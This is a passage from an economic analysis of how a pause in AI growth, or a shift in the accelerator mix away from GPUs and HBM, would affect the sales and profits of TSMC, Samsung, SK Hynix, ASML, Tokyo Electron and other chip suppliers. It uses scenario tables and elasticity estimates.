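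If work moved to phones and computers, TSMC would lose both wafer and packaging sales unless people bought many more devices. TSMC also makes phone processors, but at the $140 per processor assumed earlier, it would take about 18 extra phones to replace its sales from one Rubin GPU. Replacing sales from the 7 million GPUs missing in the slow-growth example would take 125 million extra phones a year, about an eighth of current world sales.

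The next table assumes that a third of accelerator orders change and that the total amount of AI work stays the same. For older processes, it also assumes that TSMC's wafer sales per chip fall by 30%.

| Substitution | Wafer sales | Packaging sales | TSMC's total sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU to custom chip with HBM | About the same | About the same | About the same |
| GPU to TSMC-made chip without HBM | Similar, but on older processes | Fall | −1.3% |
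| GPU to Samsung-made chip without HBM | Fall | Fall | −6.7% |
| New process to older one, with HBM | Fall | About the same | −1.6% |
| Data centre to existing devices | Fall | Fall | −6.7% |

By comparison, the drop in the number of accelerators in the slow-growth example, from 40 million to 12 million H100-equivalents a year, would cut TSMC's sales by about 14%.

Other customers might take some of the freed capacity. An analyst on the July call suggested that demand for 3-nanometre and newer chips was 30% to 50% higher than TSMC could supply. Wei wouldn't give a number but called the gap very big. If demand was 40% above supply, it could fall by 29% before the factories making these chips had spare capacity. Wei also warned that customers' forecasts are too high when added together. Much of the unmet demand is for AI chips, so a halt would reduce that demand as well as existing orders.

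### Orders that could go to Samsung's factories

Samsung already makes Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU, so it could gain quickly if data centres bought more LPUs and fewer GPUs. *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조* (박, 2026) reports that Samsung's foundry, which makes chips for other companies, also continued to win orders for 2-nanometre high-performance chips, including from a large cloud company.

Samsung could gain a lot from a small shift in sales away from TSMC. Samsung's chip division sold 6.4 trillion won ($4.8 billion) of non-memory products in the third quarter, about a tenth of TSMC's sales. That figure includes chips that Samsung designs itself. If TSMC lost 6.7% of its sales to Samsung-made LPUs, it would lose $3.1 billion in sales a quarter. Even if Samsung's revenue from the LPUs were only half that amount, its non-memory chip sales would rise by about a third.

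Other designs would take much longer to move. Wei said that choosing a manufacturer, testing the design and building up production takes about five years. A halt would also weaken one of the main reasons to leave TSMC, its shortage of capacity. A customer who turned to Samsung in 2026 because of that shortage might find plenty of capacity at TSMC two years later.

Samsung's foundry also depends on HBM because it makes the base dies for Samsung's own HBM stacks. 박 cites higher sales of these dies as a reason the foundry's results improved in the third quarter. If LPUs replaced HBM, the foundry would gain orders for processors but lose orders for base dies.

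### What the Korean companies earn from memory

The table gives results for the third quarter of 2026, when a trillion won was worth about $750 million. The SK Hynix figures come from Nam's *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (2026), and the Samsung figures come from 박 and from Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026).

| Business | Sales (trillion won) | Operating profit (trillion won) |
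|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 104.6 | 83.3 |
| Samsung, all chips | 147.1 | 106.5 |
| Samsung, memory only | 140.7 | Not given |
| Samsung, phones, televisions and appliances | 52.1 | −0.8 |
| Samsung, displays | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Samsung, whole company | 195.3 | 107.4 |

SK Hynix kept 80% of its sales as operating profit, mostly because prices rose. 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, reports that the company shipped about 10% more DRAM, including HBM, in the third quarter than in the second, while the average DRAM price rose by a high-20s percentage. It shipped slightly less flash, but flash prices rose by about 25%.

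These results don't divide sales or profit between HBM and ordinary DRAM. However, SK Hynix has agreed HBM quantities and prices for 2027 with its main customers, and it expects the new prices to considerably narrow the gap in profitability between HBM and ordinary DRAM. Since HBM prices are rising, this suggests that HBM has recently been the less profitable of the two. *SK Hynix's HBM paradox* (Li, 2026) also connects the surge in DDR5 with SK Hynix's power to raise HBM4 prices.

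### Why a move away from HBM could cost little in a shortage

SK Hynix can use much of its DRAM capacity for either product, so an HBM buyer has to offer at least what the same wafers would earn as DDR5. HBM needs far more wafers per gigabyte because its dies are larger and the stacks need extra processing and testing, as Choi Jung-dong of TechInsights explains in 박 (2026), in *AI가 바꾼 공식…"메모리 공급난, 몇 분기로 안 끝난다*. Suppose it needs three times as many. At the average DRAM price used earlier, $15.20 per gigabyte, HBM would have to sell for

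3 × $15.20 ≈ $46 per gigabyte

just to bring in as much money per wafer, before counting the cost of stacking.

If a customer paid only $30 per gigabyte for HBM, SK Hynix would earn about 50% more by selling the same wafers as ordinary DRAM. It would lose nothing if that customer switched to accelerators without HBM, as long as other customers bought the extra DRAM without the price falling. But if ordinary DRAM fell to $5 per gigabyte, HBM would earn as much per wafer at only $15, and a customer paying $30 would be very valuable again.

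In late 2026, the shortage looked likely to last. According to 董, SK Hynix's managers said that customers wanted more than twice as much as the company could supply, and that DRAM and HBM capacity up to 2029 was effectively sold out. They expected supply to fall short of demand until 2030. Samsung also expects AI-driven demand to far exceed supply in 2027, according to Xinhua.

Taken at face value, these figures mean that SK Hynix could lose half its demand before it had unsold memory. But they describe demand without a halt, and customers who fear a shortage often ask for more than they need. "Sold out" also includes orders still under negotiation. SK Hynix has signed long-term contracts with 14 customers, covering a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The contracts usually last five years and include deposits and an agreed range of prices.

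The contracts would give SK Hynix time to convert wafers from HBM to other products. They would protect it less against a general fall in prices, because prices can move within the agreed range and customers in trouble could ask for new terms. HBM demand is also concentrated in the United States, which Dan Kim, TechInsights' chief strategy officer, expects to account for 97% of it in 2026. A halt in the United States alone could therefore reduce HBM sales nearly as much as a worldwide one.

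Nvidia's move from 12-die to eight-die stacks would cost SK Hynix little, even without a shortage, because each extra stack would need its own base die and assembly. Dies in the next generation, HBM4E, also hold more data. If each held 4 gigabytes instead of 3, an eight-die stack would hold 32 gigabytes, compared with 36 for a 12-die stack today.

### How the same move could lower all memory prices

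If too many wafers moved from HBM to ordinary DRAM, prices could fall for both. Let h be the share of the world's DRAM wafers that HBM uses, and m the share of those wafers that memory makers move to ordinary DRAM. The supply of ordinary DRAM then rises by

h × m ÷ (1 − h).

If HBM takes 25% of the wafers and half of those switch to other DRAM, the supply of other DRAM rises by 12.5/75, or about 17%. The 25% is an assumption, because Samsung and SK Hynix don't say in their results how they divide their wafers. The table shows how much the increase depends on it.

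| HBM's share of DRAM wafers | A quarter of HBM wafers move | Half move | All move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4% | 9% | 18% |
| 20% | 6% | 13% | 25% |
| 25% | 8% | 17% | 33% |
| 30% | 11% | 21% | 43% |

Buyers who gave up HBM might use ordinary DRAM instead, but they wouldn't need all of the extra supply. If HBM takes three times as many wafers per gigabyte, 4.2 of the 12.5 wafers that move to ordinary DRAM would be enough to replace every lost gigabyte. The other 8.3 would add 11% to the supply for everyone else. If buyers switched to chips that work from SRAM, most of the 17% increase could be left over.

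A change of that size could move prices a lot, because buyers of memory don't adjust their purchases much when the price changes. A phone or a server needs a certain amount of DRAM, and few people buy an extra phone because memory is cheap. The price elasticity of demand, e, is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If e is constant, increasing supply by a fraction r multiplies the price by (1 + r)^(−1/e).

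| Elasticity (e) | Price change with 17% more supply | Change in sales of ordinary DRAM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −14% | 0% |
| 0.5 | −27% | −14% |
| 0.3 | −40% | −30% |

At a price elasticity of demand below 1, memory makers would sell more ordinary DRAM but earn less from it. HBM prices would probably fall too once existing contracts ended, because makers would no longer earn as much by using the same wafers for DDR5.

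This calculation assumes that demand for ordinary DRAM doesn't otherwise change, which is too optimistic for a severe halt. If buyers ordered 70% fewer accelerators, as in the slow-growth example, and memory makers moved 70% of their HBM wafers to ordinary DRAM, the supply of ordinary DRAM would rise by 23%. Data centres would also need less of the ordinary DRAM that goes into the same racks as the accelerators. Prices could then fall much more than the table shows.

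A mild change would be easier to absorb. SK Hynix expects the amount of DRAM that customers can obtain to grow by around 25% in 2027, so an extra 17% is about eight months' growth. If demand for inference kept growing as fast as before, the surplus would soon disappear. Memory makers could also leave some machines idle or delay new factories.

Kim gives three reasons why the shortage will last: AI demand is growing fast, a new chip factory takes more than three years to build, and HBM uses so many wafers. A halt that also moved buyers away from HBM would slow the growth in AI demand and free up wafers. The long construction times would then become a problem for the memory makers, because factories they started during the shortage would open after it had ended. Samsung and SK Hynix plan to spend 800 trillion won (about $600 billion) on four memory factories in southwestern South Korea, and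 SK Hynix is building another in Yongin.

### Chinese memory makers

Memory makers would shift wafers from HBM to products where Chinese competition is growing. The Chinese company CXMT has about 30% of China's DRAM market, and YMTC has almost 40% of the country's flash market, according to Kim. Neither sells a significant amount in North America, though both are looking for customers there. Choi expects CXMT to use its new capacity mostly for DDR and LPDDR for now, with less going to HBM.

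If Chinese companies added 5 wafers of ordinary DRAM for every 100 that the world now uses for all DRAM, and half of the HBM wafers were switched to ordinary DRAM, the supply of ordinary DRAM would rise by 17.5/75, or 23%. At an elasticity of 0.5, the price would fall by 34%, compared with 27% without the Chinese expansion. The 5 wafers are an invented figure, but any Chinese expansion would make the price fall further.

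Choi argues that Chinese expansion should push the Korean companies further towards HBM and other expensive products. A halt could prevent that shift by reducing demand for HBM just as ordinary DRAM became more competitive. The Korean companies would have some protection as long as American data centres bought no Chinese memory, and lower prices would give American buyers less reason to consider a new Chinese supplier. Competition would be strongest in China and in cheap phones.

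### What separates Samsung from SK Hynix

Samsung is the more diversified company, but its other businesses gave it almost no protection from memory prices in 2026. Chips accounted for 99.1% of its operating profit in the third quarter, according to 정 (2026), in *'반도체의 힘' 삼성전자, 영업익 99% 책임…스마트폰·가전 적자 '극과 극'*. The next table shows what each company would have earned in that quarter if memory prices had been lower and sales volumes and costs had stayed the same.

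| Fall in all memory prices | SK Hynix's operating profit (trillion won) | Samsung's operating profit (trillion won) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 107.4 |
| 10% | 72.9 (−13%) | 93.3 (−13%) |
| 30% | 52.0 (−38%) | 65.2 (−39%) |
| 50% | 31.0 (−63%) | 37.1 (−66%) |

Both Korean companies would stay very profitable even if prices halved, but they would lose most of their profits. TSMC has less to lose from a fall in prices. Wei told analysts that TSMC hadn't raised prices four or five times over because its customers couldn't survive it. A halt would hurt TSMC mainly by reducing or changing what it made, while the Korean companies could lose a large part of their profits even if they sold as much memory as before.

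The table leaves out the benefit of cheaper memory to Samsung's phone business. In the third quarter, Samsung lost 0.6 trillion won on phones and network equipment and 0.2 trillion on televisions and appliances. If cheaper memory turned that combined loss into a profit of 4 trillion won, the gain would offset a fall of only about 3% in memory prices. Samsung's foundry could also win LPU orders, but its sales are too small to offset a large loss on memory.

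SK Hynix doesn't make phones and has no foundry business comparable to Samsung's, so it has to find new customers within the memory market. One possibility is flash drives for storing idle KV caches. The company plans to sell more of them, and this use would continue under a halt. Samsung also sells server drives, so the two companies differ little in this respect.

SK Hynix has a lot of money to see it through a downturn. At the end of September its cash exceeded its debts by 98.7 trillion won, more than four times its operating costs for the quarter. But it plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026 and to spend much more on factories in 2027 than in 2026. If memory prices fell sharply, it could save money fastest by postponing equipment purchases for those factories.

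## What would the change in mix do to the Netherlands and Japan?

Chip factories buy many of their machines and materials from Dutch and Japanese companies. In the third quarter of 2026, world sales of chipmaking equipment were 45% higher than a year earlier, according to SEMI (2026), the industry's trade association. A halt could change equipment sales much more sharply than chip sales.

### Why toolmakers depend on growth

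A factory can use the same machine for many years, so it buys new ones mainly to increase its output or to make a new kind of chip. Suppose a memory maker has 100 machines, all busy. To raise its output by 20% one year and 10% the next, it orders 20 machines and then 12. Its output reaches a record in the second year, but the toolmaker's orders fall by 40%.

Now suppose the original 100 machines can only make HBM, and buyers switch to other memory, so HBM output falls by 10% instead of growing by 20%. The memory maker needs only 90 machines, so it orders none instead of 20. If HBM output grows by 20% the following year, the maker needs 108 machines and orders eight. Companies that sell equipment for the other memory get extra orders, unless factories already have spare machines for it.

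Toolmakers also earn money from machines they have already sold. ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, sold €3.29 billion of service and upgrades in the third quarter, 28% of its total sales of €11.7 billion, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*. Upgrade sales are less secure than service sales. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says in Earnings Whispers' *ASML Holding N.V. Q3 F2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) that customers like upgrades because they add capacity quickly in existing factories. A factory with spare capacity would have little reason to buy one.

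Orders already placed would delay the effect of a halt. ASML (2026) told investors in July that it had orders for nearly all the standard EUV machines it planned to make in 2027. Some customers have since expressed interest in machines for 2029 and 2030. Nordqvist points out that these are not completed sales and that forecasts can change before delivery.

To isolate the effect of the change in mix, the rest of this section assumes that the total amount of AI work stays the same. Factories then keep expanding unless switching to different chips leaves them with spare capacity.

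### What each kind of chip needs

A factory builds a chip in dozens of layers. For a typical layer, machines deposit a thin film on the wafer, coat the film with a light-sensitive material, print a pattern with light, and etch away the parts the pattern leaves exposed. Other machines later thin the wafer, cut it into dies, and test and package them.

The printing step, lithography, uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) or extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 in the most advanced DUV machines, so it can print finer details in one exposure. DUV machines can produce some of the same details by printing and etching a layer several times.

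| Chip | Lithography | Other wafer processing | Stacking and packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor, 5 nm or newer | EUV for the finest layers, DUV for the rest | Many very thin films | Interposer and large substrate if it uses HBM |
| Processor, 7 nm or older | Mostly or entirely DUV | Fewer advanced films | Depends on the memory |
| HBM | Same as ordinary DRAM | Same as ordinary DRAM, plus copper connections through the silicon | Very thin dies in stacks of eight or twelve |
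| Ordinary DRAM | EUV for a few layers, DUV for the rest | Deep, narrow capacitors | Single dies or simpler stacks |
| Flash | DUV | Hundreds of films with very deep holes through them | Stacks of dies, usually connected by thin wires |

### ASML

In the second quarter of 2026, ASML sold €3.8 billion of EUV machines, which no other company makes, and €2.8 billion of other machines. Makers of logic chips, such as processors, bought 51% by value and memory makers 49%. These figures don't separate AI chips from other logic, HBM from ordinary DRAM, or DRAM from flash, so they don't show how much of ASML's business depends on AI accelerators.

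A move from HBM to ordinary DRAM would hardly change which machines factories need, because the same machines print both. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030* (2026) quotes ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, as saying that customers report very strong demand for both. The risk to ASML is that ordinary DRAM takes fewer wafers per gigabyte. In the earlier example, 8.3 of every 100 DRAM wafers were left over when half of HBM's wafers moved to ordinary DRAM.

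If memory makers had planned to add capacity for 20 more wafers, they would then need to add only about 12, a cut of 42%. Memory provides 49% of ASML's machine sales and machines provide 72% of its total sales, so ASML could lose up to

0.42 × 0.49 × 0.72 ≈ 15%

of a year's sales. The real loss would be smaller, because some memory machines go to flash factories and some DRAM machines help customers move to newer processes. DIGITIMES reports that newer DRAM processes need more EUV layers, so those purchases could continue. In a shortage like that of 2026, memory makers might also build everything they had planned and sell the extra DRAM.

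ASML is becoming more dependent on memory makers. In July it expected machine sales to them to rise by more than 75% in 2026, compared with a little over 25% for advanced logic. South Korean customers provided 45% of its revenue in the first quarter, according to heise online's *Lithography systems* (2026). SK Hynix alone plans to spend about $8 billion on ASML's advanced machines, according to TrendForce's *ASML Raises 2026 Sales Outlook to €36B–€40B on Memory, Logic Demand* (2026). If SK Hynix postponed buying equipment for its new factories to save money, ASML would lose sales that year, even if SK Hynix had no spare machines.

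For logic chips, the effect depends on how old a process buyers move to. TSMC's 5-nanometre process and Samsung's 4-nanometre process both use EUV, so chips such as the Cerebras wafer and the Groq 3 LPU still need ASML's most expensive machines. ASML says customers are already expanding at 5 and 4 nanometres, as well as 3, because AI products use a variety of chips. TSMC's original 7-nanometre process, however, uses only DUV. The same circuits take up more area at 7 nanometres, so a large shift to that process could increase orders for DUV machines if existing 7-nanometre factories were full. ASML expected to ship about 130 immersion DUV machines in 2026, twice as many as standard EUV machines, but an immersion DUV machine costs less than half as much.

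A lasting move to older processes would also give chip makers less reason to buy High NA machines, ASML's newest and most expensive kind of EUV machine. Fouquet said in October that Samsung would begin using High NA for mass production in 2028 and TSMC around 2030. Chip makers that no longer needed to shrink their circuits could adopt it later than that.

Of the substitutes for HBM, flash would be the worst for ASML. Flash makers add capacity to a die mainly by stacking more layers of memory cells rather than printing smaller cells, and they don't use EUV. If buyers stored more data in flash and less in HBM, more of the spending on new factories would go to makers of deposition and etching machines.

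### ASM International and Besi

ASML accounted for 89% of the three Dutch toolmakers' combined sales in the third quarter, so the effect on the Netherlands depends mostly on ASML. The other two are more specialised, and a change in mix could affect them proportionally more.

ASM International makes machines that deposit films one layer of atoms at a time. Factories need these films most for the newest transistors, in which the gate, the part that switches the current, surrounds the channel on all sides. ASM (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of €1,159 million, 44% more than a year earlier at constant exchange rates. Advanced logic was the main reason for the growth, with strong investment at 2 nanometres and the first substantial sales for 1.4 nanometres. Memory sales also rose strongly, particularly for DRAM connected with HBM. ASM gave no percentage for AI or HBM.

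A shift to older processes would therefore hurt ASM most. ASM expects the market for its products to be a "solid double-digit" percentage larger at 1.4 nanometres than at 2, so it earns more from each new generation. If accelerators stayed at 5 or 7 nanometres, ASM would lose that increase even if factories processed more wafers. It also sells equipment for mature logic, mainly to Chinese customers, but their factories mostly make simpler chips, and a halt would create no new demand for those.

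A move to custom chips would hardly affect ASM, since Google and Amazon use the same advanced processes as Nvidia. If demand shifted to ordinary DRAM, ASM would keep part of its memory business, because some of the films used in HBM also go into other fast DRAM. A shift to flash would probably help less, since the chief executive said HBM-related DRAM was the main source of growth in memory that quarter and didn't mention flash.

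Besi makes machines that place dies in packages and bond them together. Its third-quarter revenue was €283.4 million, more than twice as much as a year earlier, and its orders were €342.6 million (Sean, 2026, *What Does Besi Do?*). Besi attributes the growth to data centres, optical links and a method called hybrid bonding, but doesn't report how much each contributes or what share comes from HBM.

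Today's HBM stacks connect their dies with tiny solder bumps. Hybrid bonding joins the dies' copper pads directly, which saves height and allows more connections. One leading memory maker has ordered Besi's machines to develop hybrid-bonded HBM, and Besi expects HBM makers to adopt the method over the next two years. That may be optimistic, because SK Hynix has postponed hybrid bonding until HBM5, two generations after today's HBM4, according to a headline in Bits&Chips' *Besi projects optimism for 2026* (2026).

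If HBM sales fell, Besi would therefore lose mainly future growth, while Hanmi, whose machines bond HBM with solder, would lose business immediately. Shorter stacks would also delay hybrid bonding because they leave more room for solder, though the number of dies to place stays the same whether memory makers turn 24 dies into three stacks of eight or two of twelve. Besi says the memory shortage has already prolonged the use of shorter stacks.

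Such a change can affect orders quickly. ASMPT, a competitor based in Singapore that makes bonding machines, reported record orders in the third quarter from the companies that package AI processors. But its HBM customers delayed larger investments in new technology, despite the shortage, while the industry reconsidered the best balance of memory density, heat and cost.

Chips without HBM would also need fewer of the placement machines that put processors and memory side by side on an interposer. Besi could recover some of the lost sales if designers put more SRAM on top of processors, as AMD already does with hybrid bonding. A revival in phone sales would help too. Besi's revenue fell by 2.7% in 2025 because of weak demand from phone, car and industrial customers. In *BE Semiconductor Industries N.V. Announces Q1-26 Results* (2026), the company attributes its recovery early in 2026 to expensive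 phones as well as AI packages.

Besi had some protection for the first half of 2027 because some customers asked for their third-quarter orders to be delivered then, according to EconoTimes' *Besi's Third-Quarter Order Value Nearly Doubles as Revenue Outlook Holds* (2026).

### Advantest and Disco

Japan's suppliers work at many stages of production, so the same change could help one and hurt another. The main sales categories in their accounts rarely separate AI chips from other chips, so what each company makes is a better guide to its exposure.

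Advantest makes machines that send electrical signals through a chip and check the results. HBM needs especially thorough testing, because one bad die can ruin a stack, and one bad stack can ruin a whole accelerator. A Rubin GPU has eight stacks of 12 DRAM dies, or 96 in total. If 1% of the dies were faulty and the manufacturer could not repair them, the share of GPUs without a faulty die would be

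0.99⁹⁶ ≈ 38%.

If better testing before assembly cut faults to 0.1%, the share would rise to 91%. HBM makers therefore test the dies before stacking them and test the finished stack again, and the accelerator's manufacturer later tests the whole package.

A switch to ordinary DRAM would remove several of these tests. A switch to SRAM-based chips would remove the memory tests but could add more processors to test. One rack of Groq 3 LPUs has 256 processor dies, while a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs has 144 processor dies and 6,912 HBM dies. The LPUs are smaller and simpler, so each should take less time to test, and the extra processors would probably not make up for the lost HBM testing.

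Custom chips could hurt Advantest even if they used as much HBM as GPUs do. Its American rival Teradyne has been relatively strong among companies that design their own processors, so a shift to custom chips could move tester orders to Teradyne. Advantest reports sales of memory testers separately from sales of testers for processors and other logic, but this split doesn't show how much comes from HBM or accelerators.

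Disco makes machines that grind wafers thin and cut them into dies. A new wafer is about 775 micrometres thick, and the industry standard for HBM4 limits an entire stack to the same height. A stack of 12 DRAM dies and a base die leaves

775 ÷ 13 ≈ 60 micrometres

for each die and the gap next to it. A stack of eight leaves 86. Thinner wafers warp and crack more easily, so taller stacks need more precise and expensive grinding. Nvidia's move to eight-die stacks makes this work easier, which is bad for Disco.

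A move to ordinary DRAM would hurt Disco too, though factories would still have to thin and cut those wafers. Flash would be a better substitute, because flash packages often contain eight or sixteen thin dies. Disco also sells grinding wheels and cutting blades, which wear out as customers process wafers, so sales of these would hold up better than machine sales if factories stopped expanding. Disco divides its sales into machines, replaceable tools and maintenance, and AI contributes to all three.

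### Tokyo Electron

Tokyo Electron sells machines that coat, etch, clean and bond wafers and deposit material on them. It dominates the market for machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive material and develop the printed pattern. Factories usually connect one of these to each lithography machine, so fewer orders for ASML would also mean fewer for Tokyo Electron.

But Tokyo Electron's etching machines give it a better chance than ASML has of gaining from flash. Flash makers deposit hundreds of films and then etch narrow holes through all of them. Tokyo Electron has developed a low-temperature process for this etching, though the American company Lam Research is a strong competitor.

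Flash orders would have to grow a lot to offset a fall in DRAM orders. As an illustration with made-up shares, suppose Tokyo Electron gets 60% of its machine sales from logic, 30% from DRAM and 10% from flash. If DRAM orders fell by a third, flash orders would have to double to make up for it. The company reports new-machine sales separately for logic, DRAM and flash, but this breakdown doesn't separate HBM from other DRAM or accelerators from other logic.

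A move to older processes would hurt Tokyo Electron most if the factories that run them had spare capacity, because it would lose orders from the newest factories without gaining any elsewhere. If customers had to expand their older factories, Tokyo Electron could sell them most of the same kinds of machines. The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon, which compete with ASML in older kinds of lithography, could also gain a little.

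### Package materials

Ibiden makes substrates, the multilayer boards that connect a chip package to the circuit board below. Accelerators with HBM need very large ones. TSMC has described a package with 12 HBM stacks on a substrate measuring 100 by 100 millimetres. A recent Intel desktop processor measured 45 by 37.5 millimetres, so the AI package uses about six times as much substrate. Large substrates are also harder to make without defects, so Ibiden can charge more for each square millimetre.

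A move from GPUs to TPUs or other custom chips with HBM would have little effect on total demand for substrates, though some buyers might choose a different supplier. A move to small chips without HBM would hurt Ibiden more. CPUs would be a better substitute for Ibiden than LPUs, because the largest server processors also need big substrates. Ibiden's electronics business, which it reports separately from ceramics, includes substrates for ordinary computers and servers.

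Ajinomoto makes the insulating film between the layers of nearly all high-performance substrates. An accelerator substrate with six times the area and twice as many layers as a desktop processor's would use about 12 times as much film. Ajinomoto sells to several substrate makers, so it would lose little if orders moved from Ibiden to a Taiwanese competitor. A move from data centres to phones would hurt it more, because phone processors use much smaller packages that usually contain other insulating materials.

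Ajinomoto as a whole has less to lose than Ibiden, because most of its sales are food. But functional materials, the category that includes its film, make up a much larger share of its profit than of its sales. The category also includes other materials, so its figures overstate Ajinomoto's AI business.

Resonac, a chemical company, makes an adhesive film that fills the gaps in HBM stacks. Samsung and Micron have used this kind of film, while SK Hynix uses the Namics moulding material, so Resonac would lose more if Samsung and Micron sold less HBM than if SK Hynix did. In March 2024, Resonac announced that it would spend about ¥15 billion to expand production of the film and of heat-conducting sheets to between 3.5 and 5 times the previous level. A switch away from HBM could leave some of that capacity idle.

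Hybrid bonding could also hurt Resonac, because it leaves no gaps between the dies to fill. A successful switch to it in HBM manufacturing would then help Besi at the expense of Resonac and Namics. Resonac also makes adhesive films for stacking other memory dies, so more flash production would replace some of the lost sales. The company reports results for a semiconductor and electronic materials division, which covers much more than AI.

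### Kioxia

Kioxia makes flash but no DRAM, so it has no HBM sales to lose. It could gain if operators moved idle KV caches to drives or if high-bandwidth flash (HBF) reached the market. DRAM factories can't quickly switch to flash, so a fall in HBM sales would not flood the flash market, though it could flood the market for ordinary DRAM.

The gain would be small compared with the value of the HBM in the same system. In the earlier example, a rack of Rubin GPUs holds about 1,440 conversation caches of 14 gigabytes each. If an operator stored ten idle caches for every active one, it would need about 200 terabytes of flash, which would cost about $40,000 at the price Apple pays for phone flash, about 20 cents per gigabyte. The HBM in the rack is worth about $315,000 at the price assumed earlier. Kioxia would also have to compete with Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron and SanDisk for the flash order.

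HBF has the same limitation. At the phone price, the 512 gigabytes of flash in one stack would be worth about $100, and the same amount of HBM nearly $7,800. Makers of HBF would charge more than the phone price because of the extra stacking work, but an operator would switch only if HBF still cost far less than HBM.

SanDisk shares its flash factories with Kioxia, so HBF production could make those factories busier even if SanDisk made the sale. In 2025, Kioxia demonstrated its own design for AI servers, a 5-terabyte flash module. It can read 64 gigabytes a second, about 1/25 as much as an HBF stack, so it suits stored caches and reference data better than the parameters of a busy model.

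If engineers made KV caches more compact, Kioxia would lose some of this new demand. It also depends more on flash prices than Samsung or SK Hynix do, since it sells no other kind of memory. Kioxia reports drives separately from flash for phones, but that category includes drives for ordinary computers and servers, so it doesn't show how much flash goes to AI.

| Company | Main product | Change in mix that hurts it most | Change in mix that helps it |
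|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Lithography machines | HBM to flash, or new processes to older factories with spare capacity | More DRAM and logic on the newest processes |
| ASM International | Atomic-layer deposition machines | 2 nm and newer to older processes | Faster move to 1.4 nm |
| Besi | Die-placement and bonding machines | Packages with HBM to chips without it | Taller HBM stacks, or SRAM stacked on processors |
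| Advantest | Chip testers | HBM to SRAM or ordinary DRAM | More HBM and larger processors |
| Disco | Grinding and cutting machines | Tall HBM stacks to single DRAM dies | Taller HBM stacks or more stacked flash |
| Tokyo Electron | Coating, deposition and etching machines | New processes to older factories with spare capacity | More flash, if it requires new factories |
| Ibiden | Package substrates | Large packages with HBM to small chips without it | Larger accelerators and server CPUs |
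| Ajinomoto | Insulating film for substrates | Data-centre chips to phone chips | Larger substrates with more layers |
| Resonac | Stacking films and other package materials | HBM to chips without stacked memory, or solder to hybrid bonding | More HBM stacked with film, or more stacked flash |
| Kioxia | Flash | Large KV caches to compact ones | Idle caches to flash drives, or parameters to HBF |
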